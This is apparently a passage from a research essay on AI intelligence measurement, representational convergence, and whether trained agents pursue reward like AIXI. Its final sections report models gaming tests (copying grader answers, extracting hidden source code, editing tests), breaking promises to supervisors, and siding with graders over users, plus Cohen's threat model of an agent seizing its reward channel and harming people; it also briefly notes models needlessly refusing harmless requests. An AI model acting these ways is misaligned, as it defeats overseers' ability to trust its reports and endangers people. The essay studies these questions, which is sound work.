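For example, on a benchmark with difficulty 150 and slope 0.2, a model at 140 should get 12%, a model at 150 should get 50% and a model at 160 should get 88%. Overlapping results let researchers compare an old model with a new one even if the two were never run on the same benchmark. Epoch AI explains that the numbers have no meaning by themselves. It set the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150.

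Like the universal intelligence score, the index sums up performance on many tasks in one number. But Epoch picks benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable, widely used and not yet too easy, rather than covering all computable environments. The index also has no maximum, so a rising value doesn't measure how close a model has come to an ideal.

### Why scores rise together

Epoch AI distinguishes two explanations for the general factor. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them and developers work on all of them at once. An ability that nobody paid for would not improve. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds, but only the deep world would support the idea that AI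 systems are moving towards a general ideal.

Release dates are one reason it is hard to tell whether models have a general ability or have improved at many skills separately. If developers improved mathematics and French separately every year, newer models would be better at both, so scores on the two would correlate across models of different ages even if progress in one never helped the other. Epoch AI reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks but warns that benchmarks covering a wide range of release dates tend to show higher correlations.

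A partial remedy is to estimate the expected score for a model's release date, then analyse how far each model lies above or below it. When Krakauer did this, the first component's share fell from 90% to 77%. In Zhu's data, the first factor's share of the variation common to the benchmarks fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, though with so few models the true drop could be anything from zero to over 30 points. A dominant factor remained in both cases. But models released in the same month also differ in size and cost, and a larger budget improves scores across benchmarks. Zhu reports that *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) corrected for the expected effect of scale, which lowered the average correlation between benchmarks from 0.64 to 0.48. That is still substantial, and neither correction can rule out the contingent world.

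Krakauer argues that the general factor is now breaking up. On four benchmarks, its share was 92% among models from 2023 and early 2024, and 64% among models released after September 2024, when companies began to specialise in long reasoning. The 64% figure comes from only four models, which is far too few. Zhu's later and larger sample shows no sign of a collapse, although it uses different benchmarks.

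Krakauer also removed the general factor from the scores and found that seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative and that all ten averaged −0.24. This average is little evidence of trade-offs, because arithmetic alone produces nearly the same number. The five benchmarks have almost equal weight in the general factor, so what remains of each model's five scores must add up to roughly zero. Five equally variable quantities that always add up to zero have an average correlation of −0.25. The pattern of the remaining correlations is more informative than their average. Competition mathematics still correlates positively with graduate-level science, and school arithmetic with writing short programs.

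Epoch's second component is a clearer sign of separate abilities. Models score high on it if they are good at carrying out tasks on a computer but relatively bad at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all OpenAI models, so Epoch calls the component "Claudiness". It is only borderline significant. Still, Anthropic had concentrated on coding and computer tasks, and its models did not become exceptional at mathematics as a side effect. Epoch takes this as weak evidence for the contingent world.

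Zhu used an average of each model's other scores to predict its results on the work-related benchmarks. This average accounted for 77% of the variation in those results, and using three factors raised the figure to 81%. The advantage of three factors disappeared with a different family of prediction methods, which fitted the data less well. One number therefore accounts for most of the differences between language models on these tests, but probably not all of them.

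Some desirable properties of AI do not improve together. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) analysed 134 models on eight safety benchmarks and found three factors. Models that did well at refusing harmful requests tended to do badly on a test of whether they needlessly refuse harmless ones, with correlations of about −0.7. This probably reflects how strict developers chose to make their models more than a limit on ability. Still, it shows that the strong general factor depends on which tests the analysis includes.

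### Uneven abilities

The best AI systems of late 2026 are extremely good at some intellectual work. Genewein and colleagues mention a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture about quantum speed-ups, the translation of a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks, and a single batch of hundreds of mathematical manuscripts, many with computer-checked proofs.

Other abilities lag behind. Genewein and colleagues say current models are still weak at continual learning and robust planning. Chilson and Schwitzgebel wrote in February 2026 that AI systems also struggle with things people do effortlessly, such as making sense of everyday scenes and using hands skilfully.

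Part of the explanation may be that a program can check a proof or test code, which lets a model practise on millions of examples, while nobody can quickly check whether a long-term plan was good. If so, models are better at tasks where training signals are more plentiful, as one would expect in the contingent world.

A strong general factor can coexist with a weakness that every model shares, because factor analysis compares models with one another. It can show that the model that is best at mathematics is usually also best at law, but not that any model is equally good at both. If all models do equally badly on a test, their scores on it do not vary, so the test has no influence on the result.

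### Whether one number can measure intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect this kind of unevenness to last. They call AI a "strange intelligence", one that combines superhuman and subhuman abilities in patterns unfamiliar in humans. They define intelligence much as Legg and Hutter do, as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and more general intelligence as the capacity to do so across a broader range. They disagree with Legg and Hutter about what follows from this definition.

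Chilson and Schwitzgebel consider how someone might measure general intelligence as a single number. This person would have to divide all cognitive work into types of task, decide how much each type counts, measure performance on each, and combine the results, perhaps with a penalty for serious weaknesses. Because every step involves choices, a system might score 3.56 on one scale, but another scale that is about as plausible would give a very different result. People would naturally count human tasks more heavily, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel consider this unprincipled. People cannot sense electric fields in water or calculate a hundred digits of pi in their heads, and nearly all their plans would fail in interstellar space or the deep sea.

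They argue that neither a strange mistake nor a high test score is strong evidence about how general a machine's intelligence is. An image classifier that mistakes a strawberry for a poodle has a blind spot, but people fall for optical illusions and don't conclude that they lack general intelligence. A high IQ test score reveals little about a machine's other abilities, because the abilities that accompany high scores in people may not accompany them in a machine.

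Legg and Hutter score an agent's universal intelligence as a weighted average of its performance across environments. An agent can score high and still fail badly in many of them, just as a decathlete can win without being good at every event, so uneven ability alone is no objection to measuring intelligence on a single scale.

But an uneven profile makes the weights matter more. Suppose a model gets 90 points in mathematics and 50 in long-term planning, while a person gets 30 and 70. The model has the higher average if mathematics counts for more than 25% of the total, and the person does if it counts for less. Legg and Hutter's weights come from a general principle, Occam's razor, so they are less arbitrary than a list of favourite tests. But the principle doesn't determine which reference machine to use, and changing the machine can reverse a ranking. Their formula does specify weights,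 but Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right that other weights would be just as reasonable.

Weights don't affect how two systems rank when one is at least as good as the other at everything. Leike and Hutter proved that every policy is Pareto optimal over all computable environments, so no policy matches another in every environment and beats it in some. That can happen on a limited list of tasks. Genewein and colleagues' definition of superintelligence uses such a list, covering only tasks that people do, so whether AI has passed people in this sense doesn't depend on the reference machine. But people choose the list, and a system could satisfy the definition without coming close to AIXI.

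The general factor also makes arbitrary weights less of a problem, at least when comparing language models. Chilson and Schwitzgebel say that a single scale loses a great deal of information to the extent that abilities correlate only weakly. Language models' abilities correlate strongly on common benchmarks, so most sensible weights will produce similar rankings. This does not apply to comparisons between models and people, because they have different strengths.

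### Comparing what networks have learned

Systems with similar scores can work quite differently inside. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that networks are nevertheless becoming alike in how they represent the world, whatever data they learn from. A network turns each input into a long list of numbers, its *representation*, and gives similar lists to inputs it treats as similar. Researchers can compare two networks by checking whether both give similar lists to the same pairs of inputs, even though one network's lists can't be compared number by number with the other's.

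A vision model given a photograph of a dog on a beach might place it nearest to photographs of a dog in a park, a dog in snow and an empty beach. A language model given only the captions might place the photograph's caption nearest to those for the dog in the park, a child on a beach and a sandcastle. The two models share one neighbour out of three, so this item scores 1/3. The *mutual nearest-neighbour* score is the average over all items, and it is 1 if the models share every neighbour.

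Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision models with different designs, training methods and data. The models that did well on a range of vision tasks resembled one another, while the weaker ones varied more. They then compared vision models with language models on 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia, measuring what share of each item's ten nearest neighbours two models had in common. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more closely it tended to match the vision models. The highest scores were about 0.16, or fewer than two shared neighbours out of ten on average. Chance would give about 0.01. The researchers left open whether 0.16 means strong agreement with some noise or weak agreement with large differences still to explain.

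Huh and colleagues suggest three pressures that push networks towards similar representations. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so training on many tasks narrows the options. Larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, if there is one. Networks also tend to learn simple solutions, which should keep large networks from learning needlessly complicated and idiosyncratic ones. This tendency is related to Occam's razor, and they cite Solomonoff in support of it.

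For an idealised world, they also derive where some networks would end up. If a network learns to tell which things occur together, the similarity it assigns to two things a and b approaches this quantity, up to a constant:

```
similarity(a, b)  =  log [ P(a and b together) / (P(a) · P(b)) ]
```

If beaches and boats appear together eight times as often as they would by chance, their similarity is ln 8, or about 2.1. Photographs and text would lead to the same values if each recorded everything about the events behind them. But it is hard to express a belief in free speech in a picture or to fully convey a solar eclipse in words, so Huh and colleagues expect the values to be alike only as far as the shared information allows.

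### Later tests of likeness

Researchers have since found several problems with the measurements. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that some measures of similarity rise with the size of the networks even when the networks have no real similarity. Longer lists of numbers produce more accidental similarity. Deeper networks also make a chance match more likely, because researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other, which means 768 comparisons for networks with 24 and 32 layers, and report only the best result.

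To correct the similarity scores, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the captions so they no longer match their images, and repeat the comparison many times. They set a threshold above nearly all the shuffled results and count only similarity that exceeds it. If the real score is 0.30 and the threshold is 0.20, the corrected score is (0.30 − 0.20)/(1 − 0.20), or 0.125. After the correction, the correlation with language ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for a measure that compares the overall arrangement of all items, but stayed near 0.85 for one that compares nearest neighbours. They conclude that networks increasingly agree on which items are close together, but not on how far apart they are.

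Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that correcting the best match over many layers can remove a trend, so whether networks agree on the overall arrangement remains open. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues, more basically, that nobody can assess the hypothesis without saying which kind of sameness it means. A loose enough standard makes almost any two networks equivalent on a small sample, and a strict one makes agreement practically impossible.

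The measured likeness between image and text models depends heavily on sample size. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with up to 15 million items to choose neighbours from, and the score dropped from 0.135 to 0.008. With only 1,024 items, the nearest neighbour of a car may be the only other car. With millions, the nearest neighbour in the vision model is a car photographed from the same angle, while in the language model it is a caption about the same make. The score held up if the number of neighbours grew along with the collection, and pairs of vision models or pairs of language models stayed alike in the larger collections. Koepke and colleagues infer that image and text models agree on broad categories but organise the details differently. The trend towards greater likeness also levels off for recent language models.

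That levelling off may have come from poor captions. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) tested 21 language models in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* The models' scores on a general knowledge test correlated with their likeness to a vision model at 0.46 for the Wikipedia captions and at 0.66 for detailed captions written by people. Cutting the detailed captions to a tenth of their length lowered the correlation only to 0.59, so clarity seems to matter more than length. Pairs of one image model and one text model scored a little above 0.3, while pairs of the same kind scored about 0.5. These tests again used 1,024 items at a time, so Koepke and colleagues' doubts about fine detail still apply.

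Together, the results support a modest version of the hypothesis. Better models tend to group things in more similar ways, across quite different kinds of data, but the evidence for a single detailed representation of reality is weak.

### Shared mistakes

Agreement on right answers is a poor measure of similarity, because any two good models will agree on them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) instead compares pairs of models on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. On a leaderboard with 71 models, the two models gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. On another, with 349 models and usually more options per question, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

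Models from the same company agreed more often, by about seven percentage points on the larger leaderboard, and models with the same basic architecture by about eight. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even after Kim and colleagues allowed for company and architecture. This matters when developers use one model to grade another, because the grader accepts wrong answers it would also have given.

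*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) tested 37 models on more than 12,000 questions, and there were 160 that none of the models answered correctly. On one of these, all 37 chose the same wrong answer out of nine, and on six others, 36 did.

Some of this agreement may come from the questions. If the answer key is wrong, good models will agree on the correct answer and be marked wrong. A question can also have one wrong answer that is much more plausible than the rest. Accurate models make few ordinary errors, so faulty and misleading questions account for more of their mistakes, which would raise their agreement even if the models worked quite differently. Someone would have to check the questions to find out how much of the trend this explains.

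### How systems can become alike without approaching AIXI

Companies train their models on overlapping collections of internet text, mostly with variants of one architecture, the transformer, and the same basic objective of predicting the next token. They then compete on the same benchmarks. Two models with so much in common would resemble each other even if no ideal form of intelligence existed. Huh and colleagues acknowledge part of this explanation, noting that researchers often aim for human-like systems and favour designs that suit existing chips, and that both habits make models more alike.

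Architecture alone may account for a surprising amount of the similarity between models. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that untrained language models, with random settings, were more alike than trained ones, with similarity scores of 0.864 and 0.612 respectively. These figures may exaggerate the point, because Gröger and colleagues found the measure to be sensitive to network size. But they show why a high similarity score alone is not evidence that two models have discovered the same truths.

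A system can also become more like others without becoming much more capable, or the reverse. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) describes a text model with 109 million parameters, trained with an objective other than next-token prediction. It matched a vision model more closely (0.184) than a language model with 72 billion parameters did (0.154), though the larger model is presumably more capable. Herbst and colleagues found no significant link between how closely a language model resembles vision models and how well it does on school mathematics problems.

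Even if AI systems agreed perfectly about the world, most of the convergence claim would remain open. Huh and colleagues propose that models converge on a statistical model of one reality, the one that produced the training data. Solomonoff's predictor would approach the same statistics if it saw enough of the same data, so two excellent models of human text should resemble each other and Solomonoff's predictor when predicting human text. They could still differ completely when predicting the output of a random program, and most of the environments AIXI is meant to handle are of that kind.

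Shared mistakes are more direct evidence of common causes. If two models were alike because both were close to the best possible predictor, they should agree mainly on correct predictions. When they make the same avoidable mistake, they differ from that predictor in the same way. Some shared mistakes are unavoidable, since a popular misconception in the training text could mislead even Solomonoff's predictor for a while. One could separate the two explanations by testing models from different companies on unfamiliar sequences for which the best possible prediction is known, such as the output of random context trees. If newer models became more alike on these sequences only by getting closer to the best prediction, the ideal would explain their likeness. If they also shared deviations from it, their common data and methods would have to be part of the explanation.

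## Whether trained agents come to pursue reward as AIXI does

Two systems could make the same predictions and use them to pursue opposite goals. AIXI uses its predictions to collect reward, so a system that converges on AIXI's behaviour must also pursue reward. This matters for safety because AIXI's goal is the reward signal itself. If people reward AIXI for curing diseases, it will cure diseases only until it finds a better way to get the reward.

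### Why AIXI Labs expects convergence

AIXI Labs, which announced its launch in July 2026, studies variants of AIXI to work out how very capable agents might behave and how to make them safer. Its founders argue, but have not proved, that agents which keep learning and plan far ahead approach some version of AIXI. Textbook theories of reinforcement learning usually assume that an agent can recover from any mistake, but some real-world mistakes are permanent, so a capable agent has to recognise dangers it has never experienced. AIXI's theory can describe such generalisation, and the founders think current AI systems already look more like AIXI than like the textbook methods. In reply to a comment, a member of the group called language models the best known approximation of AIXI. The comparison fits AIXI's predictor better than its planner, because learning to predict text doesn't by itself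 give a model a goal.

The founders are unsure how closely agents will converge on AIXI, or how they will do so. For example, they do not know how best to describe an agent that reasons about itself while it improves. Cole Wyeth, one of the group's researchers, provisionally holds the more modest view that AIXI is the simplest model rich enough to capture the problem of controlling a superintelligence. On this view, AIXI could be useful for safety research even if no real system converges on it. The group does not want to cause convergence, and says it would rather argue against training language models to be more like AIXI.

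### Two explanations for the same reward

In 2022, Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argued in *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward* that a sufficiently advanced agent would probably try to take control of the process that delivers its reward. Cohen explains the argument in the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. He imagines a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera reads the number, and a computer passes it to the agent as reward.

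The agent's reward might equal the number on the box or the number the camera sees. Both explanations fit its past rewards as long as nothing has come between the box and the camera. To find out which is right, the agent can hold a sheet of paper with a "1" on it in front of the camera. The reward will jump to 1, and the agent will have learned that it can get full reward without improving the world.

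Whether this experiment is worthwhile depends on how far ahead the agent plans. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that honest work earns a reward of 0.6 a day, that the agent considers the box explanation nine times as likely as the camera explanation, and that the experiment replaces a day of work. The agent loses 0.6 if the box explanation is right, but gains 0.4 that day and every day afterwards if the camera explanation is right. The experiment is then worthwhile for an agent that plans at least 14 days ahead, but not for one that plans only one day ahead.

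The full argument has six assumptions:

1. **The agent forms hypotheses at least as well as people do, including hypotheses about where its reward comes from.** An agent that plays one unfamiliar video game after another has to work out what earns points in each. People can think of the camera explanation, so a very advanced agent should think of it too.
2. **It plans rationally under uncertainty.** It will therefore pay for information that is worth the price.
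3. **It does not start out with a very strong bias against the camera explanation.** Under the Solomonoff prior, if the camera explanation took 10 more bits than the box explanation, the agent in the example would have to plan about 1,500 days ahead for the experiment to pay off. With 30 more bits, it would have to plan over four million years ahead.
4. **Experiments are cheap.** A clever agent can usually find a cheap one.
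5. **An agent with many possible actions can probably do anything that no theoretical argument rules out.** This includes taking lasting control of its reward.
6. **A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat people in a contest for control, if the contest is winnable.**

The last two assumptions make the conclusion catastrophic. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* describes an agent that is rewarded when its camera detects a smile, so it glues a photograph of a smiling person onto the camera. It might then eliminate anyone who could remove the photograph. Even after that, raising its chance of keeping the reward from 99.9999% to 99.99999% would slightly increase its expected total reward. It would therefore keep using more energy to protect the camera, and eventually leave people too little to grow food.

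Cohen does not think the assumptions always hold. The third fails for a chess program, because the program could explain its rewards by the rules of chess, and an explanation involving a computer on Earth would be far more complex. The fourth can fail for an agent that cares only about the next few rewards. He has also designed an agent that violates the second, but he expects ordinary progress to produce agents that satisfy it.

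For trained systems, the first assumption is the most contentious. AIXI looks for the source of its reward because it is defined to maximise reward. A trained network might accurately model how its developers calculate reward and still pursue something else.

### Reward as a message from developers

The commenter who objected to the AIXI Labs announcement sees reward as a way for developers to convey what they want. In AIXI's mathematics, reward does not stand for anything, so the commenter is not surprised that an agent built to maximise it ignores what people meant by it. The commenter thinks advanced AI is better described by an *assistance game*, in which an AI tries to further a person's goals, which it must learn from the person's signals. People learn what others want even though they know that their eyes and nerves stand between them and the world, and an AI that knows about its camera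 could do the same.

Developers usually pretrain a network on text first, and from this it learns what people generally mean by a request. Then, during reinforcement learning, an automatic grader or a person scores each attempt at a task such as fixing a bug. If two of a model's eight attempts pass the grader's tests, training reinforces what the model did in both, even if it cheated in one.

Each attempt is a separate, usually fairly short *episode*. Training can work without the model seeing its score, and the model normally receives no reward after release. AIXI, by contrast, observes its reward in every cycle and plans for the total over its whole lifetime.

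The commenter thinks developers have settled on this method because it conveys their wishes fairly well. A short episode is easier to judge than a year of work, and pretraining may make it easier to predict how a model will generalize to new tasks. Developers could move to longer episodes, but probably only if they could still convey their wishes. The commenter would like to see a realistic series of agents in which each serves people better than the last until one suddenly ignores what they mean. This request is reasonable because AIXI Labs' claim implies that progress will take such a turn at some point.

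Nobody from AIXI Labs answered this objection in the comments. One possible answer is that the training method will change. Companies want models that work for weeks and learn on the job. Such a model might receive feedback many times during a task, perhaps as text it can read, which would make its situation much more like AIXI's.

Training on many kinds of task may also favour models that work out what will earn a high score, because doing so is useful in every task. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) argues that training favours a pattern of thought to the extent that the behaviour it produces causes training to select it. A desire for reward meets this standard, but so do other motives. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that the assumptions that make reward-seeking plausible also make a family of similar motives plausible.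 For example, a model that wanted to pass tests but didn't care about the reward for passing them could do equally well in training.

### How often models exploit their tests

Models already engage in *reward hacking*, which means scoring well without doing the intended task. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models from four companies on office-like computer tasks that offered shortcuts. In one task, the model had to extract certain records from a large log. OpenAI's o3 found a file with the grader's answers and copied them in two steps, compared with about eight for the honest method.

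The share of runs with an exploit ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The share was 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3, which had the same pretraining as R1-Zero. R1-Zero's later training consisted of reinforcement learning, while V3's relied mostly on examples to imitate. This suggests that reinforcement learning encourages exploits, although the two models' later training may have differed in other ways. Simple precautions, such as removing access to the answer file, cut exploits by 87.7% without lowering the success rate. But models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks cheated more often on harder versions.

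Cheating can make a model's abilities hard to measure. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one case, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The test consists of more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains. METR uses the results to estimate how long a task the model can complete half the time:

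| Treatment of cheating | Estimated task length |
|---|---|
| Counted as failure | 11.3 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours |
| Counted as success | More than 270 hours |

METR does not consider any of these figures robust. The universal intelligence score would count every rewarded success, however the agent achieved it. A system that learns to cheat can therefore get closer to AIXI's score while becoming less useful.

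Models look for loopholes even after they have been closed. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) ran coding models three times on each of 20 hard tasks from large open-source projects, after removing the solutions and blocking internet access. Nearly every model tried to find the answer instead of working it out, mostly on the hardest tasks. Gui considers this a shortcut that the models learned in training environments where answers had leaked. Some of the searching may be innocent, since an engineer might also check whether someone has already fixed a bug. Gui did not count routine browsing of a project's history as cheating. An agent like AIXI would also search if it thought an answer might be there, so the behaviour fits both a learned habit and a desire for reward.

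If a general desire for reward caused most reward hacking, a model that cheats in one setting should tend to cheat in others. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested this in 21 games with four types of planted loophole, and found that a model's behaviour in one setting did not predict its behaviour in another. This is some evidence against a single general motive, but the result may partly reflect that some loopholes were much easier to find than others.

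These results do not show whether reward hacking has become more common since 2025. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns against pooling rates from different tests, because the tests differ in the chances they give a model to cheat and in how researchers define cheating. It also draws no general conclusion about whether larger models cheat more.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

We can learn little about a model's motives from how often it reward hacks. A model that does what its developers intend and one that does whatever its grader rewards will behave identically as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, tell the two apart by changing what models believe. They trained two copies of the same model on many invented documents. In the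 first copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The second copy's documents reverse these preferences.

Both copies then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, although breaking the promise would help them complete a coding task. A model that follows its developers should break the promise less often in the first copy than in the second, and a model that follows its grader should do the opposite. The researchers tested two versions of o3, saved early and late in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. Each percentage comes from about 300 attempts:

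| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version had broken its promise about as often before it saw any of the documents. Learning that the grader rewards honesty made it honest, even though the same documents described leadership as wanting the task finished. A test in which models could falsify reports gave similar results.

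Højmark and colleagues also used choices unrelated to honesty, such as whether to write code with single or double quotation marks. During training, o3 increasingly sided with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and invented European laws. Its preferences among the other three changed comparatively little. The researchers checked the method on models they had trained to please a particular authority, and it identified that authority in most tests.

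They also tested two models that had learned to edit the tests that graded them, after Redwood Research trained them in a way that rewarded cheating. In Cohen's example, this would be like holding a sheet of paper in front of the camera. On one choice of coding style, the average shift towards the grader's preference was 33 percentage points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the version that cheated. For Kimi K2.5, the shift was 2 points for the original and 15 for the version that cheated. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so the training had apparently taught these models more than how to edit tests, though the effect was much weaker in Kimi.

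These experiments are the best evidence for AIXI Labs' side of the dispute. Reinforcement learning made o3 more responsive to what it believed would earn reward, even when its developers wanted something else. But the trend comes from one training run of one family of models, and most of the tasks were short coding problems. These versions of o3 also had no safety training, while the commenter's argument concerns the whole process by which developers shape a model. The invented documents may also have changed more than the beliefs they were meant to change.

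AIXI pursues reward in every setting, but Højmark and colleagues stress that a model may seek it in only some. For example, a model might think about graders during coding tasks that resemble its training but not in ordinary conversation.

### What would show that a model values reward itself

A model might seek high scores only because they help it achieve something else, such as keeping developers from changing it. Højmark and colleagues' method does not distinguish this from valuing reward for its own sake, but further experiments could. Four possible motives lead to different predictions:

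| Motive | If the grader's preferences change | If the model can edit its recorded score | If nobody will use the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habit of using a learned trick | Repeats the trick | Ignores the score | Repeats the trick |
| Doing what developers intend | Still follows the developers | Leaves the score alone | Still follows the developers |
| High scores as a means to another goal | Follows the grader | Edits the score if that serves the goal | Loses interest in the score |
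| Reward for its own sake | Follows the grader | Edits the score | Still tries to raise the score |

Researchers could use invented documents to convince a model that the grader still calculates scores but nobody uses them to train models or decide which to release. If the model still changed its behaviour to suit the grader, that would suggest it valued the score itself or had a very general habit of pleasing graders. The researchers could then let the model finish a task honestly and discover that it could overwrite its score. A model that only wanted to pass the tests would have no reason to overwrite it.

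AIXI would also give up some reward now to get more later. Training in separate short episodes gives a model little reason to do this across tasks. A model deliberately doing badly on one task to gain control over the grading of future tasks would be much stronger evidence that models converge on AIXI's behaviour than any amount of cheating on single tests.

Such experiments may become harder as models get better at recognising tests. In one example from Højmark and colleagues, a model had to choose between what users wanted and what a grader wanted. It reasoned that it should side with the users because graders would reward that choice.
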